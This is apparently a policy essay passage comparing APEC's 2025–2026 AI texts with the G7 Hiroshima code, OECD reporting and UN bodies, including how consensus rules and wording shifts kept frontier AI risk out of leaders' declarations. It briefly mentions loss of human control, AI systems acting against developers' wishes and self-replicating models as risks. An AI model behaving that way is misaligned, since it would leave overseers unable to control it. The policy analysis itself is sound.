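# APEC's limited role on frontier AI safety compared with other forums

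## How APEC decides and who its members are

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is one of the few international bodies in which the United States, China and Taiwan all take part. The most capable AI models depend heavily on companies in those three places. Yet the AI texts that APEC's leaders adopted in 2025 and 2026 concern growth, skills and investment, and contain almost nothing about the severe harm such models could do.

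APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue group and has focused mainly on trade and growth ever since. Its best-known goal dates from 1994, when leaders meeting in Bogor, Indonesia, agreed on free and open trade and investment by 2010 for industrialised members and 2020 for developing ones. The 21 members range from the United States, China, Japan and Russia to Papua New Guinea and Peru. A secretariat in Singapore supports them with around 60 people, about 17 of them diplomats on loan, according to APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Members pay a combined US$5 million a year into the central budget, according to APEC's *How we work*, and some also make voluntary contributions to projects. Each year a different member hosts the main meetings and names the official who chairs them. South Korea hosted in 2025 and China in 2026, and APEC (2025) lists Viet Nam and Mexico as the next two hosts.

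### From working group to leaders' text

Under the structure APEC describes, a member's proposal for leaders to adopt a sentence about dangerous AI models would normally start in a working group, where officials and technical experts deal with a single policy area. One of four main committees then considers whether the proposal fits the priorities that leaders and ministers have set. Above the committees, senior officials meet several times a year, chaired by the host, and write recommendations for ministers and leaders. Ministers consider the proposal at their own meetings, and the leaders, who meet once a year, adopt the final text.

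At every stage, a text goes forward only if no member objects. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry traces this consensus rule to APEC's Seoul Declaration of 1991. Brunei therefore has the same power to block a sentence as the United States. Because members can object early, in meetings without journalists, readers can't tell from the published text whether a member blocked a missing sentence or nobody proposed it.

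APEC members have no legal duty to carry out what their leaders adopt. The Shenzhen Outlook, which leaders adopted in China on 19 November 2026, sets out the forum's "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" (APEC, 2026). The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, rests on treaty obligations. China's foreign ministry holds that APEC members still have a political and moral responsibility to try to carry out what they agree, according to the Chinese commentator 听风译码 (2026) in *APEC不签条约* ("APEC signs no treaties"). The commentator compares APEC to a chat group for the owners of flats in one building, where nobody can issue a fine but everyone knows by the next day if someone takes over the shared corridor.

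This looseness may help. *APEC at a Glance* (APEC, 2018) argued that members find it easier to raise topics in APEC that would be difficult in a more formal setting. A government also has less reason to fight a sentence that creates no legal obligation. APEC's record on trade, its main subject, is less encouraging.

### Port Moresby and Gyeongju

In November 2018, APEC's leaders ended their meeting in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, without a joint declaration. It was the first such failure in the forum's 29 years, according to DW's *APEC leaders fail to agree on joint statement* (2018). The dispute was over one sentence in the draft: "We agreed to fight protectionism including all unfair trade practices." Swire (2018), in *Water Wars*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that China took the sentence as a rebuke of itself and would not sign, that the United States would not remove it, and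 that the other members supported it. If that is right, one member blocked the declaration over a sentence the other twenty accepted.

Papua New Guinea's prime minister issued a chair's statement instead. In APEC's *The Chair’s Era Kone Statement* (2018), the host wrote that most economies agreed to the text while "a small number" held other views on three of its 29 paragraphs, all of them about trade. The phrase suggests that China was not the only member with complaints, though the others may have objected to different lines. The statement does not contain the word "protectionism". Most of the year's work survived, including an action agenda on the digital economy. Alan Bollard, who then ran the secretariat, stressed in a statement from APEC (2018) that members had reached "full consensus on almost all of the draft declaration". A veto at APEC therefore does limited damage, because it denies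 a text the leaders' joint authority but the host can still publish an account of what most of them wanted.

Seven years later, in Gyeongju, South Korea, the leaders did agree on a joint text, by narrowing what it covered. The Gyeongju Declaration (APEC, 2025) does not mention the WTO or the multilateral trading system. Instead, the leaders "note the various discussions on the current state and future of global trade", which commits nobody to a view. The previous year's declaration had covered both, and analysts saw the change as reflecting Washington's views, as Business Recorder's *APEC leaders for shared trade benefits* (2025) reported, although President Donald Trump had left before the summit began. Heo Yoon, a professor of international trade at Sogang University in Seoul, read the omission more broadly, as the members acknowledging, at least to some degree, that a free trade order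 built on the WTO would be difficult to restore.

When the largest members disagree, the consensus rule tends to produce either an open failure to agree or a text that omits the disputed subject, and since 2018 any host has had good reason to prefer the omission. All 21 members belong to the WTO, and APEC's own staff describe the two bodies as working towards the same goals. If the leaders could still leave the WTO out of their text, the lack of a paragraph on catastrophic AI risk is not very surprising.

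### Why "economies", and how Chinese Taipei takes part

APEC calls its members "economies", officially because they engage with one another as economic entities, mostly on trade and economic questions. The word also lets Taiwan and Hong Kong participate alongside states without being called states. China views Taiwan as its own territory, a claim Taiwan's government rejects.

Taiwan joined APEC in 1991 under the name Chinese Taipei, at the same time as China and Hong Kong. All three are listed as participants in the joint statement from that November's ministerial meeting in Seoul (APEC, 1991). South Korea had brokered the terms, which British diplomats described in a file catalogued as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) 1991* (1991). Taiwan gave up several proposed names that implied sovereignty. China had wanted to exclude all officials from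 Taiwan's foreign ministry, but settled for a rule that neither the foreign minister nor the deputy could lead the delegation, while ministry officials at director-general level and below could attend under their own titles. *No Need to Beg China?* (2016), an academic history based partly on interviews with officials of the time, attributes the outcome as much to changes inside Taiwan, in its surroundings and in the diplomacy itself as to Beijing's permission.

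Taipei and Beijing still disagree about what the 1991 memoranda mean. Taiwan's foreign ministry, in a statement covered by Taiwan News, argues that the memorandum Taiwan signed does not mention a "one China" principle and gives Taiwan equal standing, and that in China's memorandum APEC merely took note of Beijing's position. Beijing says Taiwan may attend so long as it follows the one-China principle, the memoranda and established practice. The Global Taiwan Institute's *APEC's Continued Salience for Taiwanese Diplomacy* (2021) describes Taiwan's status in APEC as that of a full member economy, though not a sovereign country.

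In practice, Taiwan's president does not attend APEC leaders' meetings, a custom that dates from the first one, in Seattle in 1993, according to Sing Tao Daily's *深圳APEC* (2026). Taiwan normally sends a former official or a business executive instead.

The arrangement came under strain in 2026, when China was host. Taipei asked for written guarantees of equal treatment and complained that its invitation had come by email instead of by letter. A Chinese spokesperson responded to the complaint in Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026). President Lai Ching-te insisted that Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis", according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026). In September, Taiwan's labour minister travelled to Nanjing for an APEC meeting, the first ministerial-level visit to China under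 Lai, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event* (2026) reported. In November, Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer, represented Lai at the Shenzhen summit, where all 21 economies adopted the Outlook, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026). In *Shenzhen APEC*, the columnist Singh (2026) argued that full attendance and an agreed text deserved credit in themselves.

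Before flying out, Shih told reporters that Taiwan is an indispensable partner in the AI industry, according to Reuters' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026). That is hard to dispute for frontier AI, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the advanced processors that Nvidia and other firms design, and developers train most of the leading models on such chips. Any international scheme to track or limit the computing power used for those models would need Taiwan's cooperation. Taiwan's representative at Gyeongju, Lin Hsin-i, discussed semiconductors with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on the margins of the APEC meeting there.

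Taiwan also belongs to the WTO, as a separate customs territory, but not to the other main forums where governments discuss frontier AI. The United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971, and Taiwan is not a member of the G7 or the OECD. It did not take part in the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and direct US–China talks involve only those two governments.

### Security in an economic forum

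APEC's leaders have addressed security matters before, although the forum deals with trade. Its focus on trade may therefore not fully explain why it has said nothing about severe AI risk, even if that risk is a security matter.

They did so first in Shanghai on 21 October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. ChinaFile's *Asia Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), Free Trade, and the 2001 Summit* describes this as the first time APEC dealt explicitly with a non-economic issue. The leaders' statement connected the issue to APEC's usual business, calling terrorism "a direct challenge to APEC's vision of free, open and prosperous economies" and reaffirming the free-trade goal in the next paragraph (APEC, 2001). Most of the practical measures involved both security and commerce, including cutting off terrorist finance, securing airports and ports, linking customs networks, and protecting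 telecommunications and energy supply. The leaders also pledged to implement two UN Security Council resolutions "faithfully and immediately", which is strong language for a forum without binding rules.

In the Bangkok Declaration of 2003, the leaders agreed to dedicate APEC both to prosperity and to "the complementary mission of ensuring the security of our people" (APEC, 2003). They committed to eliminate the danger from the spread of weapons of mass destruction by strengthening non-proliferation regimes and enforcing export controls. They also promised to secure stockpiles of shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, regulate their production and brokering, and ban transfers to buyers other than states.

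A companion statement on health security is the closest precedent for AI. Just after the SARS outbreak, the leaders pledged to keep dangerous pathogens physically secure, to put strict export and import controls on dual-use biological materials and equipment (those with both peaceful and military uses), and to establish or promote codes of conduct for bio-scientists. AI policy discussions include similar measures, with model weights (the files that hold a trained AI system) in place of pathogens.

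APEC's mandate therefore does not forbid security issues, but it took a push to include them. The Taipei Times (2003) reported that President George W. Bush campaigned for his war on terror throughout the Bangkok summit, despite complaints from some countries that APEC's economic focus had become blurred. The US government was pleased with the result, and the White House's *APEC Announces Important Commitments on Security* (2003) presented the pledges as a complement to the Bogor trade goals. Both texts also followed a shock that every member had felt or feared.

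A sceptic could also object that APEC was mostly supporting rules that others had written. The Shanghai statement relies on Security Council resolutions and the Bangkok statement on existing non-proliferation regimes, while frontier AI has no comparable treaty. This objection seems stronger than the one about mandate, but the code for bio-scientists counts against it, because the leaders left each economy to set up or promote its own.

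### Frontier AI safety and four questions

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from those models, including mass-casualty misuse (such as help with a biological weapon), major cyberattacks and loss of human control over the systems. Online scams, data breaches and lost jobs are separate problems, and a government can work hard on all of them without addressing frontier AI safety. Official texts often cover both kinds of problem with a single word such as "trustworthy".

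Four questions make it possible to compare the forums where governments discuss AI:

1. Who takes part?
2. What do the forum's texts contain about severe risk?
3. What does the forum ask of the companies that develop frontier models?
4. Who checks whether anyone has kept their promises?

APEC's membership suits work on frontier AI better than that of any other forum, because the United States, China and Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced AI chips and takes part as "Chinese Taipei", all have a seat and an equal say. But APEC has very little power to verify or enforce commitments. Its secretariat is small and cannot inspect anything. Even at the 2003 Bangkok summit, the high point of APEC's work on security, leaders promised only to discuss their own progress each time they met.

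## APEC's AI texts from Gyeongju to Shenzhen, 2025–2026

APEC's members agreed on five main texts on AI between November 2025 and November 2026. The leaders adopted the first, the APEC AI Initiative, in Gyeongju. Two more came out of meetings in Chengdu, China, in July 2026, and the leaders adopted the last two in Shenzhen that November. The later texts mention risk more often than the first, but the leaders themselves almost stop using the term "AI".

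### What the leaders agreed in Gyeongju

South Korea, the host in 2025, promoted AI under the slogan "AI for all". In August it held a ministerial meeting on digital policy and AI in Incheon, where Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, promoted American AI exports and light regulation. At the Gyeongju summit, President Xi Jinping pressed for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in Shanghai that July to coordinate AI development and rules. Neither the Initiative nor any of the four texts of 2026 mentions the proposed organization.

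South Korea, the United States and China disagreed about who should write the rules for AI, but all three wanted more people and companies to use it, and the leaders based the Initiative on that shared goal. The text (APEC, 2025) covers 2026 to 2030 and has three objectives: economic growth through AI innovation, wider participation through capacity building (training, advice and shared experience), and investment in infrastructure and energy. One clause acknowledges "member economies' different approaches to their respective AI policies", so no government had to change its own policies.

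Three goals follow, each with a list of actions:

- **AI transformation.** Economies review their own readiness for AI and its impact, if they wish, and exchange policies and good practice.
- **AI capacities.** Governments train officials, workers, small businesses and the public.
- **Infrastructure investment.** Governments and companies look for ways to pay for data centres, cloud computing, power sources and grids.

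The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the Initiative. "Growth" appears five times, once about growth in the use of AI itself, and "voluntary" appears four times, including once in a heading. "Models" appears once, in a phrase about public-private partnerships.

Leaders can address a danger without calling it a risk, so counting words is a crude test. They do promise to keep improving the "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" of AI, and to promote public awareness of its responsible use. But the stated purpose of the awareness work is to strengthen consumer confidence, and "secure" mostly describes infrastructure and "ecosystems". Secure infrastructure would not prevent a developer from training a dangerous model. The reviews of AI's "impact" might have covered severe harm, but their stated purpose is to help each economy understand its own AI development and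 adoption and choose its priorities.

The Initiative contains no requests directed at companies that develop frontier models. Its only requests to businesses are to invest voluntarily in infrastructure and to use AI to run energy systems more efficiently.

The most concrete new institution is an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which South Korea decided to set up, fund and operate by itself. The leaders only "acknowledge" that decision. The center's stated work is capacity building, innovation and information-sharing, which doesn't include testing frontier models, but South Korea could presumably add safety training without asking the other 20 members.

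Two groups of officials, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, review progress on the Initiative at a joint meeting each year, with a final review in 2030. The steering group includes the results in its annual report to senior officials. In the reviews, members mostly share information about their own activities. The leaders set no numerical targets, so it is hard to see how a member could fail a review.

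### The two Chengdu statements

The texts first mentioned risk in July 2026. On 23 July, the ministers responsible for telecommunications and digital policy met in Chengdu, in a meeting chaired by Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology. In their statement (APEC, 2026), they named three risks: online scams, data breaches and the "deliberate misuse" of AI and other new technologies.

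The ministers were clearly most worried about scams. They expressed "deep concern" about the spread of scams across the region, which they said threatened people's finances and trust in the digital economy. They did not elaborate on the misuse of AI or limit it by severity, so the phrase, read literally, covers both a fraudster who clones a voice and a terrorist who uses a model to help make a biological weapon. It does not cover loss of human control, because an AI system can act against its developers' wishes without a malicious user.

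The ministers also asked a little more of companies than the leaders had. They encouraged industry "to enhance accountability" and to promote secure and reliable use of AI, without specifying which companies should do what. Their support for open-source models and projects with "strong security assurance", during both development and use, may matter more. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and try to strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. A government could read "security assurance" to include tests for dangerous capabilities before release. But in software work the term usually means checking that code is free of exploitable flaws, which is probably what the ministers meant.

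The next day, China hosted an APEC forum on AI in the same city, which produced its own statement. APEC (2026) lists four priorities from it: "the secure development and deployment of AI", responsible adoption, good conditions for innovation, and broad participation. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the full text in Chinese and English. The text encourages AI development that "prioritizes security and promotes innovation that addresses risks".

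The sentence sounds closer to frontier AI safety in Chinese than in English because the Chinese version uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". A Chinese official could accept it as a call to put safety first, and an American official could accept it as a call for good cybersecurity, without the two settling which they meant.

According to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026), participants at the forum said the next challenge was no longer to develop more powerful models but to turn the technology into practical benefits. On that view, frontier models are mostly a matter for others. But they also called for greater transparency from AI developers and for "interoperable governance approaches", meaning rules that work together across borders. Neither request appears in the forum's statement.

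A commitment to hold AI policy dialogues during the Digital Economy Steering Group's plenary meetings did survive. The listed subjects are innovation, adoption, access and "other emerging issues", and members promise to remain "open to new developments as AI evolves". This wording doesn't exclude frontier risk. For example, a member could propose a session on how governments test whether models can help with cyberattacks, as an emerging issue.

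Other members could resist the proposal, and the officials attending would mostly be specialists in digital trade and data policy, with no power to commit their governments on security. At best, such a dialogue might let smaller economies hear what American, Chinese and Korean evaluators have learned. That would be useful, and easier to agree on than a sentence in a leaders' declaration.

### How "AI" became "digital and emerging technologies"

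China wanted more than a dialogue on AI from its year as host. Its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, opened the host year's first senior officials' meeting in December 2025 by repeating Xi's priorities, which included AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In August 2026, China proposed results for the leaders' summit, including one on AI, APEC (2026) reported from a meeting in Dalian. Five days before the summit ended, China still wanted "tangible outcomes" on AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026).

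APEC gave some details on 16 November in an account of the senior officials' talks. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), China had proposed a statement that would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy, call for "safe and trusted development" and address digital divides. A day later Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials, told reporters that members had reached an important consensus on AI. He said they had discussed its "safe deployment and responsible application", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). He did not explain what the consensus was.

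On 19 November the leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook and, with it, a statement on employment, but no statement with AI in its title. The employment statement, in the English version from APEC (2026), mentions AI only in the name of the 2025 Initiative. The word "safety" also occurs once, in a line about occupational safety and health. In the first 13 paragraphs of the Outlook's English text, published by APEC (2026), "AI" again appears only in the Initiative's name. Elsewhere the leaders write of "digital and emerging technologies", often where earlier APEC texts had "AI":

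| Earlier wording | Leaders' wording, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (Chengdu ministers) | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies" (Outlook) |
| "digital and AI transformation of sectors" (Chengdu ministers) | "digital and emerging technologies transformation across key sectors" (Outlook) |
| "navigate the AI transition" (Initiative) | "navigating the digital and emerging technologies transition" (employment statement) |
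| "foundational AI knowledge" (Initiative) | "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" (employment statement) |

The phrase "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" looks as if someone replaced "AI" in an older sentence, since a person drafting from scratch would be unlikely to write it. The broader term could still have an innocent explanation, such as a wish to cover robotics or quantum computing too.

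In the Chinese version of the Outlook, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) ("2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook"), as released by the state news agency Xinhua, the leaders still warn against deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", as the ministers did in July. Almost everywhere else, the Chinese wording follows the English and uses the broader term, as does the Chinese employment statement, APEC's *亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026). The simplest explanation is that negotiators changed the English late and the Chinese translation kept one phrase from an earlier draft, though China may have kept the phrase on purpose. APEC does its business in English, so the English wording is probably what the members agreed.

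China's proposed AI statement may well have become the employment statement. Both encourage the use of new technology in health care, education and energy, and both address unequal digital access. In the Outlook, the leaders commend the AI Initiative and, in the same sentence, endorse the employment statement to "continue this important work". This evidence is circumstantial, and APEC's account, as EconoTimes relayed it, gave neither a title nor a full draft to compare. If the two are the same text, the call for safe and trusted development disappeared within three days.

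The public record does not show which of APEC's 21 members wanted the wording changed, or why. China seems unlikely, since its officials kept talking about AI. After the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi described the employment statement as helping to align cooperation on "AI and other new technologies", according to Xinhua's *APEC Shenzhen meeting new peak in Asia-Pacific economic cooperation* (2026). The United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced AI chips on 16 November. This shows how tense the subject was that week, but not that Washington edited the text.

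After paragraph 13, the Chinese text of the Outlook mentions AI only in the name of the year's digital and AI ministerial meeting, so the rest of the document does not make up for the missing word. It mentions "digital and emerging technologies" again in passages on energy and farming, as tools for improving both and as consumers of electricity. The leaders discuss other dangers in some detail. They encourage economies to cooperate on risk assessment for energy security and to share experience of preparing for energy emergencies. They also promise to fight corruption, illegal logging and illegal fishing. Risk assessment and emergency planning are also central to frontier AI safety, so the leaders could have modelled a sentence on AI on the energy passage.

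The Outlook's one warning about misuse is also milder than the ministers' version. The ministers "acknowledge risks", while the leaders encourage economies to address "potential risks", even though the term covers online scams and data breaches, which happen every day. The warning does not single out severe harm.

The change of wording was a small immediate loss for frontier safety, because the July sentence committed nobody to testing a model or reporting an accident, and the broader term still includes AI. It could matter more in later negotiations, because diplomats like to reuse phrases that everyone has already accepted. A future host who wants a sentence on dangerous AI models will find little to reuse in the leaders' texts of 2026. The ministers' statement and the forum's statement are better places to start, but they have less authority.

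### Should APEC leave safety to specialised bodies?

One defence of these texts is that APEC should not be working on frontier AI safety. The leaders wrote that the Initiative "complements the work of appropriate specialized international organizations, processes, and other efforts". Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities takes technical staff and access to the model, and APEC's small secretariat has no testing function. Many APEC members build no frontier models and have more immediate needs, such as trained workers and reliable electricity. If APEC wrote its own safety principles, companies would have one more voluntary list to consult, and it might be weaker than the existing ones because 21 governments would have to accept every line.

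Among APEC's own officials, Eduardo Pedrosa, who runs the secretariat, comes closest to this view. At the Chengdu forum he described the members' different stages of AI development as an opportunity to learn from one another, and he called the Initiative "a practical framework to share expertise, build capability and advance responsible AI together". He was describing what APEC does well, though, and did not argue that it should stay out of safety.

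The counterargument is that the specialised bodies lack APEC's membership. No other regular leaders' meeting has the same 21 members. The G20 also brings the American and Chinese leaders together, but Taiwan has no seat there. In Chengdu, Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China, made a broader case for regional cooperation. He said that guiding AI in a direction that benefits everyone "requires close cooperation between APEC economies", and that its governance "concerns the future of all within the region". His remarks are an argument for APEC to discuss governance, but he did not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and China had its own reasons to want a prominent AI result from its host year.

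The disagreement is over what frontier AI safety lacks most. If that is technical knowledge, such as reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, APEC can contribute little and the division of labour makes sense. If it is political agreement among the governments whose companies build the models and the chips, APEC's membership is valuable.

The defence is convincing as a reason for APEC not to write technical standards, but much less so as a reason for it to stay silent. The Initiative names no organisation whose work it complements, and it does not encourage members to use anyone else's safety standards. APEC's leaders have backed outside rules before, on terrorism in 2001 and on weapons proliferation in 2003. A sentence encouraging economies to test the most capable models with methods developed elsewhere would follow that precedent and leave the technical work to specialists.

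## The G7 Hiroshima Process, the OECD and the United Nations

The code of conduct that the G7 published in October 2023 would be the obvious outside standard on dangerous models for APEC's leaders to endorse. The code is voluntary, like everything APEC adopts. The G7 also decides by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, so on paper it is even less equipped than APEC to deal with frontier AI. Its members still agreed on a list of severe risks that includes biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

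The G7 members could agree more easily because they are a small group of allied democracies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects companies' reports on the Hiroshima code of conduct, has a wider membership of mostly rich market economies. Of the three, only the United Nations includes China.

| Body | APEC economies that belong |
|---|---|
| G7 | Canada, Japan, United States |
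| OECD | Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, United States |
| United Nations | All except Chinese Taipei and Hong Kong (which has no seat of its own) |

### The 2023 code of conduct

The G7 began the Hiroshima Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI spread rapidly. The result, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, consists of eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems. The first is to find and reduce risks, and the G7 lists several that developers should consider when they test a model. Five bear on frontier AI safety:

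- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for non-state groups
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- the ability to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that make copies of themselves or train other models
- a chain reaction from one event that could affect "an entire city"

The code's list of risks also includes bias, privacy and disinformation. The list does not use the phrase "loss of control", but it covers at least part of that danger by including models that copy themselves or train successors, which is one way people could lose control.

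Before release, developers should test a model at several points, in secure environments, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should reduce the risks they find, keep records, and protect the model weights from theft, including by insiders. After release, they should watch for incidents and misuse, give outsiders a way to report flaws, and publish test results for every significant new model. They should also share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other developers.

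The G7 calls this "voluntary guidance" for developers to follow while governments work on more lasting rules. It also says developers should not build or release systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it set no threshold for substantial risk, so a company could release a model that most outside experts thought too dangerous and still claim to have followed the code.

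Even so, the code goes much further than any APEC text. A lack of binding force is therefore a poor explanation for APEC's silence.

### Frontier risk at the G7 in 2025 and 2026

Severe risk almost disappeared from the G7 leaders' work on AI in 2025. In their June statement on "AI for Prosperity", issued in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders promised to speed up the use of AI in government and small firms and to meet AI's energy needs (G7, 2025). They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They treated the Hiroshima Process mostly as a way to make businesses and consumers trust AI enough to adopt it, much as APEC's leaders treated responsible use in Gyeongju a few months later.

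The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 47 AI commitments in the Kananaskis statement. It contrasted them with the 24 made at the 2018 Charlevoix summit, 21 of which dealt with risks. Donald Trump took part in both summits, so his presence alone can't explain the change, although governments gave little thought to frontier models in 2018.

The G7 returned to frontier risk in 2026 but covered it more narrowly than in 2023. In their declaration of 29 May, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They did not repeat the 2023 references to nuclear weapons and self-replicating models. They promised to discuss how to make AI risk assessments easier to compare with the OECD and an international network of government testing bodies. Even these seven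 allies struggled to agree on parts of the agenda. After months of negotiation, the ministers only acknowledged AI's energy impact, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

Frontier models had become a diplomatic problem by the time the leaders met in Evian, France, on 15–17 June. On 12 June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models over national security concerns, and the company shut them down worldwide (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). Newsday described the order as a ban on foreign nationals using the models. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist".

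The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for a working session, and part of the discussion was about who would get access to American models. The leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme for other countries, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that governments needed an international forum to draw up guardrails, and that technology companies shouldn't be left to handle AI safety on their own.

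The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) contains one paragraph on frontier models. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks further, and the G7's cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice. Bitter also quotes an agreement on sharing data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing models. If governments carried out that agreement, it would matter more than further discussion among finance ministers.

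The Evian statement's paragraph on frontier models is modest, but it weakens the explanation that APEC is silent on them because its mandate is economic. The rest of the statement covers growth, energy supplies and trade imbalances, which APEC's leaders discuss every year. South Korea, a guest at Evian, also supported the statement. Five months later, South Korea, the United States, Canada and Japan adopted the Shenzhen Outlook, which has no comparable passage. Those four governments had already accepted that frontier models belong in an economic text, at least when China and Russia were not present.

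### What companies report to the OECD

Before the Hiroshima Process, the OECD's main contribution to AI policy was a set of principles that governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. They cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. In 2019 the G20, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the original OECD text, including on safety. APEC's negotiators could therefore have borrowed general language on safe AI that the forum's largest members had already accepted.

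In February 2025, the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they follow the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code. The original form had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Companies describe, for example, how they test for risks, handle incidents, protect their systems and invest in safety research. To take part, a company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. This rules out companies based in China or Taiwan.

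The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's list included 35 more by 19 November 2026, many of them second reports from the same companies. Forty of the 60 came from four APEC economies: the United States, Japan, Canada and South Korea.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Google reported in 2025 (Brookings, *HAIP Report Annex*, 2026), and an unnamed American entry on the 2026 list is probably its second report. Amazon, which reported in 2025, had pledged to report again, and the French developer Mistral AI had also pledged a report, but neither had yet appeared on the 2026 list. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were absent altogether. Other organisations on the 2026 list include a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro.

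That mixture is partly deliberate. In May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the form with separate questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications and companies that use them, which should make developers' answers easier to compare. But the OECD also wants the new version to attract small and medium-sized businesses, and readers will learn little about frontier safety from a longer list of participants if most of them have never trained a frontier model.

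Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that a company is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Companies attest to the accuracy of their own reports. The OECD may remove a company from its list of participants if its conduct turns out to differ from its report, but someone else would have to discover the discrepancy first.

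Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some leading model developers relied heavily on links to documents they had published elsewhere. The form contributed to these problems, because many questions covered only whether a company did something.

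The OECD's own review of 20 reports, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, was more favourable. It found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Several participants found that writing a report improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. They also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could punish honesty and discourage participation. That concern has some merit, but a company that expects no comparison with its rivals has less reason to give informative answers.

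### Do voluntary reports prove anything?

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hiroshima reports as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. The study examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, which roughly means AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The sample left out unlisted companies, so it does not cover all frontier developers. The results still suggest that when companies choose which risks to discuss, they will cover familiar harms and omit those most relevant to loss of control.

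Saeri and colleagues themselves offer the best reply, a comparison with climate policy. Companies once reported on climate risk in whatever format they liked. A common framework followed in 2017, which gave researchers comparable data and regulators a starting point, and its contents later became part of mandatory international standards. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. On this view, the Hiroshima reports are an early step, and it is unfair to judge them as a finished system.

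This is a good argument for keeping the reports, but emissions fell after reporting became compulsory. Emissions can also be measured in tonnes, while there is no agreed unit for the chance that a model escapes its developer's control. The climate precedent therefore supports voluntary reports as preparation for regulation and independent testing. It gives much less support for a government stopping at the voluntary stage, or for APEC simply creating a similar reporting form.

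Incident records could provide a partial check on what companies claim. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it relies on news coverage, so it will miss an accident inside a laboratory unless somebody makes it public. In February 2025 the OECD also published a common format for incident reports, with 29 criteria. Regulators in Peru and Japan, for example, could use it to describe similar failures in the same way.

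### The United Nations panel and dialogue

At the United Nations, governments agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly established it by resolution in August 2025, according to Onmanorama (2026). The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting for governments and other groups. Both cover only non-military uses of AI, so their remit includes a criminal's use of a frontier model but excludes a government's use of the same model in its own military cyber operations.

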